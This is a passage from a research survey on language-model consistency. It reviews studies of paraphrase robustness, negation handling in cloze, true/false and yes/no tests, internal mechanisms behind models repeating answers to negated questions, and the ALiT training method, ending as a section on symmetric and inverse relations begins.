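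Unlike some other papers, *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* reports that rephrasing the instructions around a question did not change the models' choices, although it did not study this systematically. It kept the answer options in their original order so that effects of position would not be mistaken for effects of wording. Faghih and colleagues gave no answer options and had models answer freely.

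### Instruction-tuned and reasoning models

Rewording also lowers the scores of chat models. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* tested 34 models on about 53,000 multiple-choice questions and five automatic paraphrases of nearly every one. Scores fell significantly, but the ranking of the models stayed relatively stable. A benchmark with one wording can therefore show which of two models is better, while overstating how well both handle questions in users' own words. The six weakest models scored almost identically, near 25%, on every benchmark, which suggests that they picked the same option number nearly every time. Such models are consistent for the same reason as the trivial baseline in Elazar and colleagues' study, and they raise the average agreement.

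Smaller tests give similar results. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) found that two models with about 7 billion parameters scored 6 to 10 points lower on science questions when the questions were reworded. *RoParQ* (2025) reports that larger models are usually more robust to rewording, though gaps remain.

Average scores also don't show changes that cancel out. Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models, with random sampling turned off, on two sets of factual questions (SimpleQA and TruthfulQA) and two of mathematics problems (GSM8K and MATH-500). GPT-4.1 answered 38.3% of the SimpleQA questions correctly in the original wording and 38.4% when scored by its most frequent result across wordings. But the two results differed on 13.9% of the questions, because some answers became wrong and others became right. The table gives the share of questions on which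 a model's answers to the different wordings did not all receive the same label.

| Model | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 40% | 31% | 32% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 28% | 16% | 12% |
| GPT-4.1 | 30% | 21% | 15% | 8% |
| Qwen 3, 0.6 billion parameters | 8% | 41% | 48% | 27% |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion | 36% | 31% | 21% | 9% |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion | 35% | 26% | 16% | 12% |

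Not all of these are contradictions. Answers to the factual questions were labelled "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted", so a model that answered one wording incorrectly and declined to answer another counts as unstable, although it never contradicted itself. Conversely, a model that gave two different wrong answers counts as stable, because both get the same label. The smallest Qwen model looks stable on SimpleQA because it got almost nothing right. Llama-3.1-8B had a rate of only 4% there, but it declined to answer about 95% of the questions.

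Faulty paraphrases could also inflate the figures. Faghih and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to write the paraphrases and two automatic checks to remove those that changed the meaning. People who reviewed about 1,250 of the remaining pairs agreed that the two questions were exactly equivalent in 92 to 98% of them. Even a few errors matter when a question has many wordings. If 3% of paraphrases were faulty, about 14% of questions with five paraphrases would have at least one faulty paraphrase, which is close to GPT-4.1's rate on GSM8K. Faghih and colleagues report that stricter checks did not change their conclusions, but the lowest rates in the table are hard to interpret. Faulty paraphrases are a much less plausible explanation for the rates of 30% or more on SimpleQA.

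Many models answered questions correctly under at least one rewording after failing on the original. Counting these answers as correct would in some cases have added 30 percentage points to a model's accuracy. Faghih and colleagues take this as evidence that the models have the knowledge but don't retrieve it reliably. That is plausible when the answer is a rare name or date, which is hard to guess, but each extra wording also gives a model another chance to be right by luck.

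Step-by-step reasoning reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. Faghih and colleagues ran six Qwen 3 models with and without long reasoning. Both reasoning and greater size made the answers more accurate and more stable on average, but considerable instability remained even with reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, also a reasoning model, changed about one answer in seven in Yang and colleagues' paraphrase control.

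Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Cracks*, studied where rewording affects a model's reasoning. They took the model's solutions to the original question, replaced the question with a paraphrase, and looked for places where the model would now have chosen a different next word. In one wrong solution, replacing "subtracting" with "winning" at such a place led the model to the correct answer. Across 100 wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, changing words at these places corrected more answers than changing random words. A paraphrase may therefore change an answer through a single early step that the later steps build on. The paraphrase's length and grammar seem to matter less, since *Hallucination-R1* (2026) found that paraphrases that made a small Qwen model fail were very similar in length and sentence complexity to those that did not.

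Agreement across paraphrases also predicts whether an answer is correct, as ParaRel's results for known facts suggest, but how well it does so depends on the task. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, measured how well this agreement separates right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Averaged over 16 models, the score was 0.84 for simple arithmetic problems, 0.77 for SimpleQA and 0.55 for high-school statistics. Repeating the question in the same words did slightly better on all three, so paraphrasing had no advantage over ordinary resampling for spotting errors.

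Newer and larger models are generally more stable under rewording, most clearly in mathematics. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, the share of MATH-500 problems with mixed results fell from 28% to 8%, while on SimpleQA it fell only from 40% to 30%. Wu and colleagues found a similar trend across 26 models on high-school statistics questions, although they added an irrelevant sentence before each question instead of rewording it. Faghih and colleagues tested no model newer than GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3, both from 2025, so their results do not show how large the effect is in the strongest models of 2026. The reformulation test that included GPT-5.4-mini contains passive-voice rewrites, but its family score combines them with negated questions, so that score does not measure rewording alone.

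## Answers to statements and their negations

If a model gives the same answer to a question and its negation, whether it has contradicted itself depends on the kind of negation and on what the tester asked it to do.

### What counts as an opposite

Two statements are contradictories if exactly one of them must be true, like "the soup is hot" and "the soup is not hot". They are contraries if they cannot both be true but can both be false, like "the soup is hot" and "the soup is cold", which are both false if the soup is lukewarm. A model therefore contradicts itself if it rejects both "hot" and "not hot", but not if it rejects both "hot" and "cold". Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) give the example of "not unattractive" in *Language models are not naysayers*, noting that it does not imply "attractive".

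A negative prefix, such as "un-" or "in-", can produce either kind of opposite. An event with a 50% chance is neither likely nor unlikely, so "not likely" describes it correctly but "unlikely" does not. However, "incorrect" means the same as "not correct" when a conclusion has to be either correct or incorrect.

The scope of "not" is the part of the sentence it applies to. In "Not the first time that they pulled that off", an example from Truong and colleagues, it applies only to "the first time", so they did pull it off. A tester who puts "not" in the wrong place may write a sentence that doesn't contradict the original. For example, "some birds can fly" and "some birds cannot fly" are both true, and the negation of the first is "no birds can fly". *Thunder-NUBench*, by Lee and colleagues, therefore tests whether models understand the negation of a whole sentence, beyond noticing a negative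 word.

### Four tests and what each requires

| Test | Example | What a consistent model does |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no question and its negation | "Is the bridge closed?" and "Is it false that the bridge is closed?" | Says yes to exactly one |
| Cloze query with and without "not" | "Birds can …" and "Birds cannot …" | Fills the blanks with different words |
| NLI pair with a negated sentence | "A dog is running" with "An animal is running", then with "No animal is running" | Changes entailment to contradiction |
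| Instruction that forbids something | "Do not mention the price" | Leaves out the price |

In NLI, the correct label also depends on which sentence the tester negates. Truong and colleagues point out that "A man owns a dog" entails "A man owns an animal", but not when both sentences are negated. A man without a dog may still have a cat. Instead, the negated second sentence entails the negated first, because a man who owns no animal owns no dog.

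A model that ignores an instruction does not contradict itself, because an instruction is neither true nor false. To find out whether the "not" in an instruction had any effect, a tester has to compare the model's behaviour with its behaviour when the instruction is absent or reversed.

### The same word after "can" and "cannot"

In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, BERT-large's most probable completion of both "Birds can …" and "Birds cannot …" was "fly". The model gave "fly" a slightly higher probability after "cannot".

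Shared words further down the two lists of predictions would be much weaker evidence of contradiction. If the first list begins with "fly, sing, talk" and the second with "talk, fly, sing", the same three words appear in both, but the model's first choices give "Birds can fly" and "Birds cannot talk", which are compatible. Some overlap is also likely because both blanks need a verb for something animals do.

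For sentences about people's birthplaces, the researchers found an 88% correlation between BERT-large's word rankings with and without "not", yet the top word was the same in only 20% of cases. They describe the two measures as agreeing well, but these figures don't clearly show this. Across the eight groups of queries, BERT-large's top word stayed the same in 0.3% to 54% of cases. For ELMo, an older model, the share was as high as 89%.

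One reviewer doubted that a high correlation showed anything about negation, since the correlations were high in general. In response, the researchers ran a control in which they changed the person in the query, for example from Einstein to Newton, instead of adding "not". In all but two groups of queries, this changed the ranking significantly more than adding "not" did. If the model took negation into account, adding "not" should have changed the ranking at least as much.

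Getting the same top word for a statement and its negation can be a poor guide to what a model has learned. BERT-large completed both "Marcel Oopa died in the city of …" and its negation with "Paris", but with a low probability each time. The cloze format doesn't let a model abstain, so two weak guesses look like a contradiction. The bird example is stronger evidence of a contradiction because "fly" had a high probability in both sentences.

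*What BERT is not* (Ettinger, 2019) avoided the problem of open-ended completions by comparing the probabilities of two given words. "Bird" should be more probable than "tree" after "A robin is a …", and less probable after "A robin is not a …". In 72 sentences of this kind, both sizes of BERT gave the true word the higher probability in every affirmative sentence and in none of the negated ones.

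The sentences come from a 1983 experiment by Fischler and colleagues, who recorded a brain response that reflects how well a word fits its context. The response, which occurs about 400 milliseconds after a person reads the word, also favoured "bird" after "A robin is not a", although people can tell that the sentence is false. BERT's preference for "bird" may likewise reflect only which words go together, so it does not show that the model would judge "A robin is not a bird" to be true.

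### Whether larger models do better

Truong and colleagues tested left-to-right models on six negation benchmarks. One contains 3,360 negated cloze queries such as "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of …", each with a list of wrong answers, here "painkiller", "drug" and similar words. The error score is the share of a model's top predictions that are on the list, weighted by their probability. Among GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, the smallest made the fewest errors. This is inverse scaling, where results get worse as models get larger, although the error score stayed below 15% at every size.

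Truong and colleagues link the trend to larger models' tendency to memorise more of their training text. A small model may also score well because it knows less, since it cannot wrongly call ibuprofen "not a painkiller" if it has never associated ibuprofen with painkillers. The score does not measure whether the model can complete the affirmative sentence. Kim, Koo and Lim similarly argue in *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies* that earlier research cannot separate errors in handling negation from missing knowledge.

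When Truong and colleagues put the affirmative sentence before the negated one, the error score rose sharply. The models tended to repeat the word they had just seen. Hiding the subject of both sentences made this worse, which suggests the models were copying the earlier sentence more than recalling facts about the subject.

On NLI pairs with negation, model size made almost no difference, and most models scored below the baseline. This flat trend is weak evidence about negation in particular because, as Truong and colleagues note, models of that period did little better than chance even on ordinary NLI without training on the task. Only models trained to follow instructions, such as InstructGPT and FLAN-T5, scored above chance on the negated pairs.

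Inverse scaling is not a general rule. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* counts only questions that a model first answers correctly. The share of these answers that changed under negation rose from 39% for the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 to 63% for the 27-billion-parameter version.

### Biased answers to true/false and yes/no questions

Judging whole sentences is a more direct test than filling in a blank, because the model must label a statement true or false. In *This is not a Dataset*, García-Ferrero, Altuna and colleagues (2023) generated 381,300 English sentences from WordNet, a database of word meanings. About two thirds of the sentences contain a negation. They made false statements by replacing a word with a randomly chosen one, for example replacing "birds" with "human bodies" in a sentence about bills (beaks). The table shows how often three models gave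 the correct label.

| Model | "Bills are commonly part of birds" and similar | "Bills are never part of birds" and similar | "Bills are commonly part of human bodies" and similar | "Bills are never part of human bodies" and similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 96.3% | 3.1% | 1.3% | 99.3% |
| Vicuna 13B | 83.1% | 85.1% | 78.0% | 2.6% |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 86.1% | 96.1% | 94.6% | 6.2% |

LLaMA called nearly every sentence true. Flan-T5 judged the affirmative sentences well, but it called almost every negated sentence false, including the true ones about human bodies. It would have looked excellent at negation on a test where all the negated sentences were false.

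García-Ferrero and colleagues also calculated a coherence score, which requires a model to give opposite labels to a sentence and its negation, whether or not the labels are correct. Flan-T5 scored highest, with 46.4% on the unaltered facts and 1.2% on those with a replaced word. Random guessing would give opposite labels to half of all pairs but scores under 1%, so the score evidently requires many sentences about the same fact to agree. These figures are therefore lower than they would be for single pairs. Some of the pairs are also contraries, meaning that both sentences can be false. If something is occasionally part of something else, the sentences with "commonly" and "never" are both false, although this should seldom matter for facts as plain as the one about birds.

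The prompt can affect these results. In *This is not a Disimprovement*, Barreto and Jana tried prompts that warn the model about negation or give it a role to play. These prompts raised accuracy on negated sentences with a replaced word by up to 25%, but raised overall accuracy by only about 3%.

In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) found similar biases in newer models. They asked 29 models 14,320 questions about words such as "probably", "might" and "must". One item states that Savir must be at the party and asks, "Is it true that it is probable that Savir will be at the party?" The correct answer is yes, or no if the question begins with "Is it false that" instead. Other items contain invalid inferences, such as from "might" to "probably", for which the correct answer is no to the "true" question and yes to the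 "false" one. A model that always says yes therefore gets the "false" questions wrong for valid inferences and the "true" questions wrong for invalid ones.

For each model, Hasan and colleagues calculated accuracy separately for questions with the answer yes and questions with the answer no, and took the lower figure. Only 9 of the 29 models scored above 50%, the level expected from random guessing. The smallest Qwen 3 model said yes to almost everything. Even on questions without negation, only 10 models exceeded 50%, so negation reveals the bias toward one answer but isn't its main cause. A model with this bias contradicts itself whenever it is asked both a question and its negation, even if it can otherwise handle the word "not".

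### "Incorrect" and "not correct"

Hasan and colleagues also compared negating the same question with a prefix ("Is it incorrect that …?" or "Is it invalid to conclude that …?") and with the word "not" ("Is it not correct that …?" or "Is it not valid to conclude that …?"). Models averaged 52.3% accuracy with the prefix and 33.6% with "not". The gap was widest in some of the best models, including two of Anthropic's Claude models.

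| Model | Accuracy with prefix | Accuracy with "not" | Yes answers with "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 17.5% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.1% | 20.8% | 66.4% |
| Gemma 4, 12 billion parameters | 77.6% | 13.7% | 75.6% |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | 91.5% | 37.2% | 56.5% |
| Qwen 3, 0.6 billion | 35.1% | 35.9% | 88.2% |

An accuracy of 17.5% on yes/no questions is far below chance, which suggests that the answers reflect a different reading of the question from the one used for scoring. English speakers often say "Is it not correct that …?" to invite agreement, and a yes then means that the statement is correct. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity. Scoring the answers by that reading reverses right and wrong and gives the first three models in the table accuracies of 79 to 86%, slightly higher than with the prefix. Frequent yes answers don't fully explain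 these scores, because models that said yes as often as these three but ignored the content would score only about 58 to 66%, given the mix of valid and invalid items.

For these three models, most of the gap therefore seems to come from ordinary English usage, and their answers to the two forms may not conflict. The larger Gemma model fits neither reading well, scoring 37% under one and 63% under the other. The ambiguity also affects some phrases more than others. Averaged over all models, accuracy was 56.5% for "Is it not probable that …?", which can also invite agreement, but only 29.2% for "Does it not follow that …?". Larger models did little better on the latter.

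Hasan and colleagues turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could, so their figures are for immediate answers. The question "Is it false that …?" has only one reading, which makes it a better test of whether a model can apply a negation.

### Judging what someone should not do

Elkins and Chun (2026), in *When Prohibitions Become Permissions*, gave 16 models 14 moral dilemmas. In one, a repairman cannot afford surgery for his daughter and has a chance to rob a store. The models had to agree or disagree with either "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store". Elkins and Chun counted disagreeing with the second statement as endorsing the robbery. The first version of their paper reported that open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under simple negation and 100% under compound negation. Hasan and colleagues repeat both figures.

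The figures come from four small models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, none of which was given a prohibition to follow. The revised paper states that the sentences are proposals to judge and that the study does not measure whether models obey prohibitions. Converting the endorsement rates back into the models' answers makes the 77% easier to interpret.

| Models | Agreed with "should" | Agreed with "should not" |
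|---|---|---|
| Four small open models | 24% | 23% |
| Eight US commercial models | 25% | 66% |
| Four Chinese commercial models | 37% | 79% |

The small models disagreed with about three quarters of the proposals in either form. A model that ignored the proposals and said "disagree" at that rate would produce the same numbers. The answers are inconsistent, but they don't show that the models mistook prohibitions for permission.

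Strictly, the two proposals are contraries, because someone can consistently reject both by holding that the action is permissible but not something a person should do. This explains little of the result, however, since human annotators found only one response in 198 that took this position.

The 100% figure comes from a more complicated sentence, "He should not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store". All four small models disagreed with proposals of this kind. But someone could disagree because they think the father should save his daughter, without approving of the robbery. Elkins and Chun caution that this sentence changes more than the negation.

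The annotators also read the reasons the models wrote after choosing an answer. Of 102 responses scored as endorsing an action, 39 did not really endorse it, and in 25 of these the written reasons opposed it. Weighted to represent all the models, genuine support was 34% with "should", 26% with "should not" and 42% with the complicated sentence, so the large rise under simple negation disappears. The small models were still inconsistent in a different way, since the chosen answer and the written reasons implied opposite views in about a third of their responses.

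The commercial models were more consistent on average but still made large errors in individual cases. In the robbery dilemma, the US models agreed with "should rob" in 40% of responses and with "should not rob" in only 2%. Random sampling does not explain such results, since seven models tested without it did not improve. Reasoning seems to help. Grok 4.1's endorsement rate differed between wordings by up to 47 points without reasoning and up to 20 points with it. Elkins and Chun hypothesize that models that are unstable in this test would also break a prohibition in their instructions, but they leave testing this to later work.

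### The objection that negated prompts are rare or odd

People usually negate a statement when someone might otherwise believe it. "A robin is not a tree" is true, but people seldom have a reason to write it, so a model trained to predict text can reasonably give it a low probability. Ettinger tested whether naturalness affects the results, using 16 further items from a study of how natural negated sentences sound. One of the natural ones was "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very …", with "easy" and "difficult" as possible endings. BERT-large preferred the true word in all the natural negated sentences and in none of the less natural ones. The sample is small, and Ettinger suspects that BERT did well on the natural sentences because such statements are common in its training text. If so, it may have learned typical phrases without learning how "not" changes a sentence's meaning.

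The negated cloze study also tested the suspicion that models see too few negated sentences. It trained a BERT model from scratch on an artificial language with equal numbers of positive and negative sentences, such as "x is good" and "x is not bad". The model correctly completed 90% of the sentences from its training but only 20% of new ones, so equal numbers were not enough. It did just as badly on new positive sentences, which shows a general failure to apply what it had learned, at least in a language with 20 adjectives. After further training to label sentences as true or false, BERT labelled every new sentence correctly.

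The oddness of the sentences is a poor explanation for models' errors on true/false questions. Two native speakers checked 220 sentences for García-Ferrero and colleagues. One found only 20% plausible as something a person might say, and the other 46%. Their judgements of which sentences were true still matched the intended labels about 90% of the time. People can therefore interpret "never" correctly even in a sentence people are unlikely to say. Flan-T5 correctly labelled only 6% of the sentences like the one about bills and human bodies.

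## Why models repeat an answer when the question is negated

A language model asked "What is not the capital of Spain?" may still answer "Madrid". The answer alone doesn't show whether the model failed to detect the "not" or detected it but didn't use it to choose the answer. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, by Yoon, Lim and colleagues, combines a large behavioural test of this error with an analysis of what happens inside the models.

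### How often models repeat the answer

Yoon and colleagues took questions from six existing benchmarks. Two cover facts, two require reasoning about invented people and places, and two ask about pictures. They negated the questions with "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means". GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, checked the 126,756 resulting pairs and rejected 17%, mostly because "never" adds a reference to time, which left 105,048.

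The answer change rate is how often a model changes its answer when a question it answered correctly is negated. The models answered only 32 to 54% of the original questions correctly, so each model's rate is based on a different set of questions.

The eight models changed their answers in 29 to 63% of cases and repeated them in the other 37 to 71%. The rate was 48.0% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 60.3% for Claude Sonnet 5. When a model did change its answer, the new answer was nearly always of the right type, such as another city. GPT-5.6 Luna also scored the answers, including its own. Three of the researchers checked a sample of answers by Gemma 3 12B, and their majority verdict on whether the model had repeated itself matched Luna's in 98% of 102 cases.

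Models repeated an answer more often when they had given it with high confidence, although the strength of this trend varied between models. They also tended to give one reply more often than others to negated questions of a given type. In 42 of 44 combinations of model and benchmark, models were more likely to repeat their original answer if it was also this most common reply. Gemma 3 12B, for example, changed its answer in 34.2% of cases where the two matched and in 53.2% of cases where they differed.

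A changed answer can still be wrong. If a person has two occupations, a model can name one in reply to the original question and the other in reply to the negated one. The second answer is wrong, but it counts as a success because it differs from the first.

### From "not" to a different answer

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a series of layers. Each layer updates the activations for every token. Within each layer, attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, while neurons work on each token separately. The model predicts the start of its answer from the activations at the last token of the prompt.

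Activation patching is a way to find out which of these parts affect the answer. Researchers run a model on two related prompts, copy some activations from one run into the other, and measure how far the answer moves. Yoon and colleagues measure a model's preference on a prompt x as

g(x) = log P(new answer | x) − log P(original answer | x)

and report the effect of a change as a share of the normal difference between the two prompts:

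shift = [g(negated) − g(changed)] / [g(negated) − g(original)]

Suppose g is 2 for the negated question, −3 for the original and 1 for the negated question after patching. The shift is (2 − 1) / (2 + 3), or 20%. A shift of 100% would mean that patching completely undid the negation's effect on this preference.

The most detailed analysis covers 1,540 pairs in which Gemma 3 12B successfully changed its answer. The "not" hardly affected the last token directly: patching that path shifted the preference by only 1.3%. It acted largely through the words that specify the type of answer, such as "the capital of". Patching the path from "not" to these words in layers 8 to 11 shifted the preference by 15.1%, and patching the path from these words to the last token in layers 22 to 25 shifted it by 21.9%. Some of the question's other words affected the last token just as much, so this is not the only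 route.

At the last token, negation changes the activations in much the same direction whatever the question is about. The average cosine similarity between the change for a single question and the mean change reached 0.85, where 1 means the same direction. Yoon and colleagues call this shared direction the negation signal. When they subtracted it at layer 24, Gemma 3 12B returned to its original answer in 41.8% of cases, compared with 4.6% without the subtraction. The direction therefore seems to encode that the answer should change, but not what the new answer should be.

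The evidence for such a direction is weaker in other model families. Subtracting the direction at layer 24 raised the share of original answers from 1.1% to 11.6% in Qwen3.5-9B and had almost no effect in Llama 3.1 8B. Subtracting it at an earlier layer worked better in Llama, producing a 21% shift on factual questions when the researchers repeated the subtraction throughout the answer.

In Gemma, later layers then turn the signal into a different answer. Some attention heads take less information from the words that identify the original answer, here "Spain", which weakens the retrieval of "Madrid". Other heads take more from "the capital of", which keeps the answer a city. Certain neurons promote particular cities, such as Paris, and tend to promote the same ones regardless of which city the model has to avoid. According to this account, the model weakens "Madrid" and promotes a default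 city, rather than working out "any city except Madrid". It can therefore repeat itself if it doesn't weaken "Madrid" enough or if the default is "Madrid".

To test whether these attention heads and neurons matter, Yoon and colleagues reset them to the values they had for the original question. Restoring five selected heads shifted the preference back by 21.4%, restoring 256 selected neurons shifted it back by 24.7%, and restoring both together shifted it back by 35.2%. Restoring randomly chosen heads and neurons from the same layers shifted it by about 2% at most.

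The role of each part is less clear. Doubling the neurons' response to negation made the original answer almost 4,000 times less probable but also made the new answer somewhat less probable, so at that strength the neurons worked mainly by suppressing the original answer. The role of one attention head is also unclear. The researchers describe it as supporting any answer of the right type, but removing its output made the original answer more probable, even though that answer is of the right type.

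### Why the change can be too weak

The same internal changes occur when the model repeats its answer, but they are smaller. When Gemma 3 12B successfully changed its answer, the attention of one head in layer 31 to words such as "Spain" fell from 36.3% to 8.6%. When the model repeated its answer, the head's attention to these words fell only from 38.1% to 17.2%. This difference is not only due to some questions being harder. On 150 questions, the model changed its answer under some forms of negation and repeated it under others, and the head's attention was still 16.2% when the model repeated its answer and 8.5% when it successfully changed it.

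Yoon and colleagues conclude that the model registers the negation but does not correct its answer strongly enough. They tested this by strengthening the correction in 606 cases where Gemma had repeated a correct answer. Gemma still repeated the answer in 94.9% of these cases when they removed the information that five heads take from words such as "Spain", in 58.6% when they doubled the neurons' response, and in 57.6% when they did both. The weak correction therefore explains only some of the failures. In the other three models, 54 to 67% of the repetitions persisted.

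It is also unclear why confident answers are harder to change. The researchers found no sign in any of the four models that the heads that retrieve the original answer support it more strongly in the failures, although one would expect this. They acknowledge that the link with confidence is so far only a correlation.

### Training the model to make a larger change

Yoon and colleagues propose a training method called Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT), which exaggerates the change the model already makes. It uses logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. If z(original) and z(negated) are the logits for the first token of the answer under the two prompts, the training target is

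z(target) = z(original) + β [z(negated) − z(original)], with β ≥ 1

The method uses the smallest β, up to 20, at which some other token beats the original answer by a required margin. In the experiment, this margin equaled the original answer's lead over the runner-up on the original question, so the model had to learn a larger correction when it had been more confident.

Suppose "Madrid" scores 10 and "Paris" 6 on the original question, and 8 and 7 on the negated one. "Madrid" still scores higher, although negation has lowered its score by 2 and raised that of "Paris" by 1. Multiplying both changes by a factor β widens their effect. "Paris" must lead by 4, so (6 + β) − (10 − 2β) = 4, which gives β ≈ 2.67 and target scores of about 4.7 for "Madrid" and 8.7 for "Paris". The model then learns to match the target probabilities on negated questions, while a penalty discourages changes to its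 answers on ordinary questions.

The researchers trained Gemma 3 12B on PopQA, one of the two factual benchmarks, and compared ALiT with three existing methods. Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of the original answer. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to give a specified alternative, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to prefer that alternative to the original. In the table, variety is 100% minus the share of the most common answer among answers of the same type.

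| Method | Answer changed, PopQA | Answer changed, other five benchmarks | Right type of answer, PopQA | Variety, PopQA | Average on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 58.1% | 46.9% | 99.7% | 90.9% | 78.0% |
| ALiT | 96.6% | 85.0% | 99.9% | 86.5% | 77.7% |
| Unlikelihood training | 99.95% | 89.4% | 54.0% | 75.2% | 78.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 96.8% | 86.5% | 100% | 8.0% | 77.0% |
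| DPO | 100% | 99.2% | 42.8% | 73.6% | 77.4% |

Unlikelihood training and DPO changed nearly every answer, but about half of the new answers were of the wrong type. Supervised fine-tuning kept the right type but produced the same few answers repeatedly. The training examples may have caused this repetition, because the researchers picked each alternative at random from the answers to similar questions. A model cannot predict a random choice, so it could reasonably learn to always give one common answer.

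ALiT has the best balance of results, but its answer change rates seem inconsistent. Yoon and colleagues report overall rates of 96.6% and 85.0%. When they split the cases by whether the original answer was also the model's favourite, the rate was 40.2% if it was and 67.1% if it wasn't. An overall rate should lie between the rates for its parts, but both overall rates are higher than either of these. The two analyses may weight the benchmarks differently, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, so it is uncertain how well ALiT works when the favourite is the answer to avoid.

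### Whether the questions are a fair test

People rarely have a reason to ask "What is not the capital of Spain?", so a model might treat the "not" as a mistake and answer the question the user probably meant. "Madrid" would then be wrong for the question as worded, but it might still help the user, and it would not contradict the first answer. This could also explain why more confident models repeat their answers more often, since a person who knows the answer well may be quicker to suspect a mistake. In Hasan and colleagues' test, the way people ordinarily use "Is it not correct that …?" explained much of the apparent failure on that wording.

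Yoon and colleagues asked people whether the negated questions were grammatical and unambiguous, but not how they would answer them. The smaller internal changes in failures don't show which explanation is right either, because a model that took "not" for a slip might also suppress the original answer less. However, the slip explanation does not predict that a model will repeat itself more often when the original answer is also its default reply. Telling models to read each question literally, or offering them "Madrid" and "Paris" as options, would help to distinguish the explanations.

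The paper also doesn't state whether the models could reason step by step before answering. The internal analysis covers the prediction at the end of the prompt, before a model writes anything. A model that first wrote "The capital is Madrid, so I need another city" could avoid the error, and in Elkins and Chun's test of moral dilemmas, reasoning made Grok 4.1 more consistent. The rates for GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 therefore don't show how these models perform with reasoning. The internal explanation is also unconfirmed for these two models, because it comes from four open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters.

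Yoon and colleagues contrast the models with people, who they argue retrieve the original meaning and use it to decide what to exclude. They did not test people and rely instead on earlier research, including the study by Fischler and colleagues that used sentences such as "A robin is not a bird". Reading such a sentence is a different task from thinking of a city that isn't Madrid. The paper also cites a 2024 study by Zuanazzi and colleagues, which found that negation weakens the brain's representation of an adjective but does not invert it. That finding sounds closer to the paper's account of models than to its account of people.

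### Other studies of negation inside models

Research on translation supports the view that models notice the "not". Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, report that six open models almost always preserved negation when translating. The researchers could add or remove a "not" in the translation by adding or subtracting a single direction in the activations. For Llama 3.1 8B and English sentences, this worked in more than 90% of cases. They changed the activations at the tokens of the source sentence, whereas Yoon and colleagues changed them only at the last token of the prompt, which may partly explain why Yoon and colleagues found a much weaker effect in Llama.

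Some models can also reason correctly with a negation. In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) gave models statements such as "John did not visit PlaceA" and asked whether "John visited PlaceA" was true, false or unknown. With two irrelevant statements added, Qwen3-8B was right 98.9% of the time. Adding or removing "not" in the relevant statement shifted the model's preference between true and false 37 times as much as the same change in an irrelevant one. The task supplies the facts and the possible answers, so the model does not have to override an answer learned in training. Doan and colleagues chose Qwen3-8B because it passed their behavioural tests, which four of seven similar models failed.

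Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, explain the failures differently. They tested models on 648 pairs of affirmative and negated prompts. A model may complete the negated prompt "An animal that cannot fly is a …" with "bird". This prompt is hard to mistake for a slip, so odd questions cannot fully explain such errors. Six open models preferred the correct one of two words in 92 to 97% of the affirmative prompts but in only 45 to 58% of the negated ones. Yet negation moved their preference in the right direction in at least 95% of cases.

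Zhou and colleagues attribute the repeated answers to attention heads in later layers that promote familiar associations, such as the one between animals and birds. Disabling attention in these layers raised accuracy on the negated prompts to between 64 and 69%. They chose the best starting layer for each model using the same prompts, so the gain may be somewhat overstated. They describe a separate shortcut that overrides the correct processing, whereas Yoon and colleagues find that the correction itself is too weak. The two explanations overlap, since a head that keeps retrieving "Madrid" could count as either a shortcut or a failure of suppression.

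They also disagree about how models reach a new answer. Zhou and colleagues found that models mostly build a representation of the negated phrase, for example by turning "not gas" into something like "solid", and rely less on suppressing the original concept. The prompts may explain part of this disagreement. "Not a gas" leaves only a few possibilities, which a model can learn as a concept, while "not the capital of Spain" leaves every other city in the world.

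Suppression also seems incomplete when a model follows an instruction to avoid a topic. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that the forbidden concept can still be detected in the activations, less clearly than when the prompt simply mentions it but far more clearly than when the prompt leaves it out. In *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025), about 30% of attention heads helped suppress a forbidden word, while 27% made the model more likely to produce it.

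An attention head's effect may depend on the test sentences. In *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) traced the effect of negation in GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to a few heads in its middle layers. Disabling these heads made the model less sensitive to negation on the researchers' own test sentences but slightly more sensitive on an outside benchmark.

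## Symmetry and inverse relations

Adding "not" to a statement should reverse a model's verdict on it. Swapping the two people or things in a statement may reverse the verdict, preserve it or leave it open, depending on the relation.

### What follows from a swap

A relation is symmetric if it holds from B to A whenever it holds from A to B, as "sibling of" does. It is asymmetric if it can never hold in both directions, like "taller than". Many relations are neither, such as "admires", since Anna may admire Ben whether or not he admires her. The inverse of a relation expresses the same fact with the two items swapped, as "child of" does for "parent of".

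| Relation | A model that accepts … | … must |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | "Anna is a sibling of Ben" | accept "Ben is a sibling of Anna" |
| Asymmetric | "Anna is taller than Ben" | reject "Ben is taller than Anna" |
| Inverse | "Anna is a parent of Ben" | accept "Ben is a child of Anna" |

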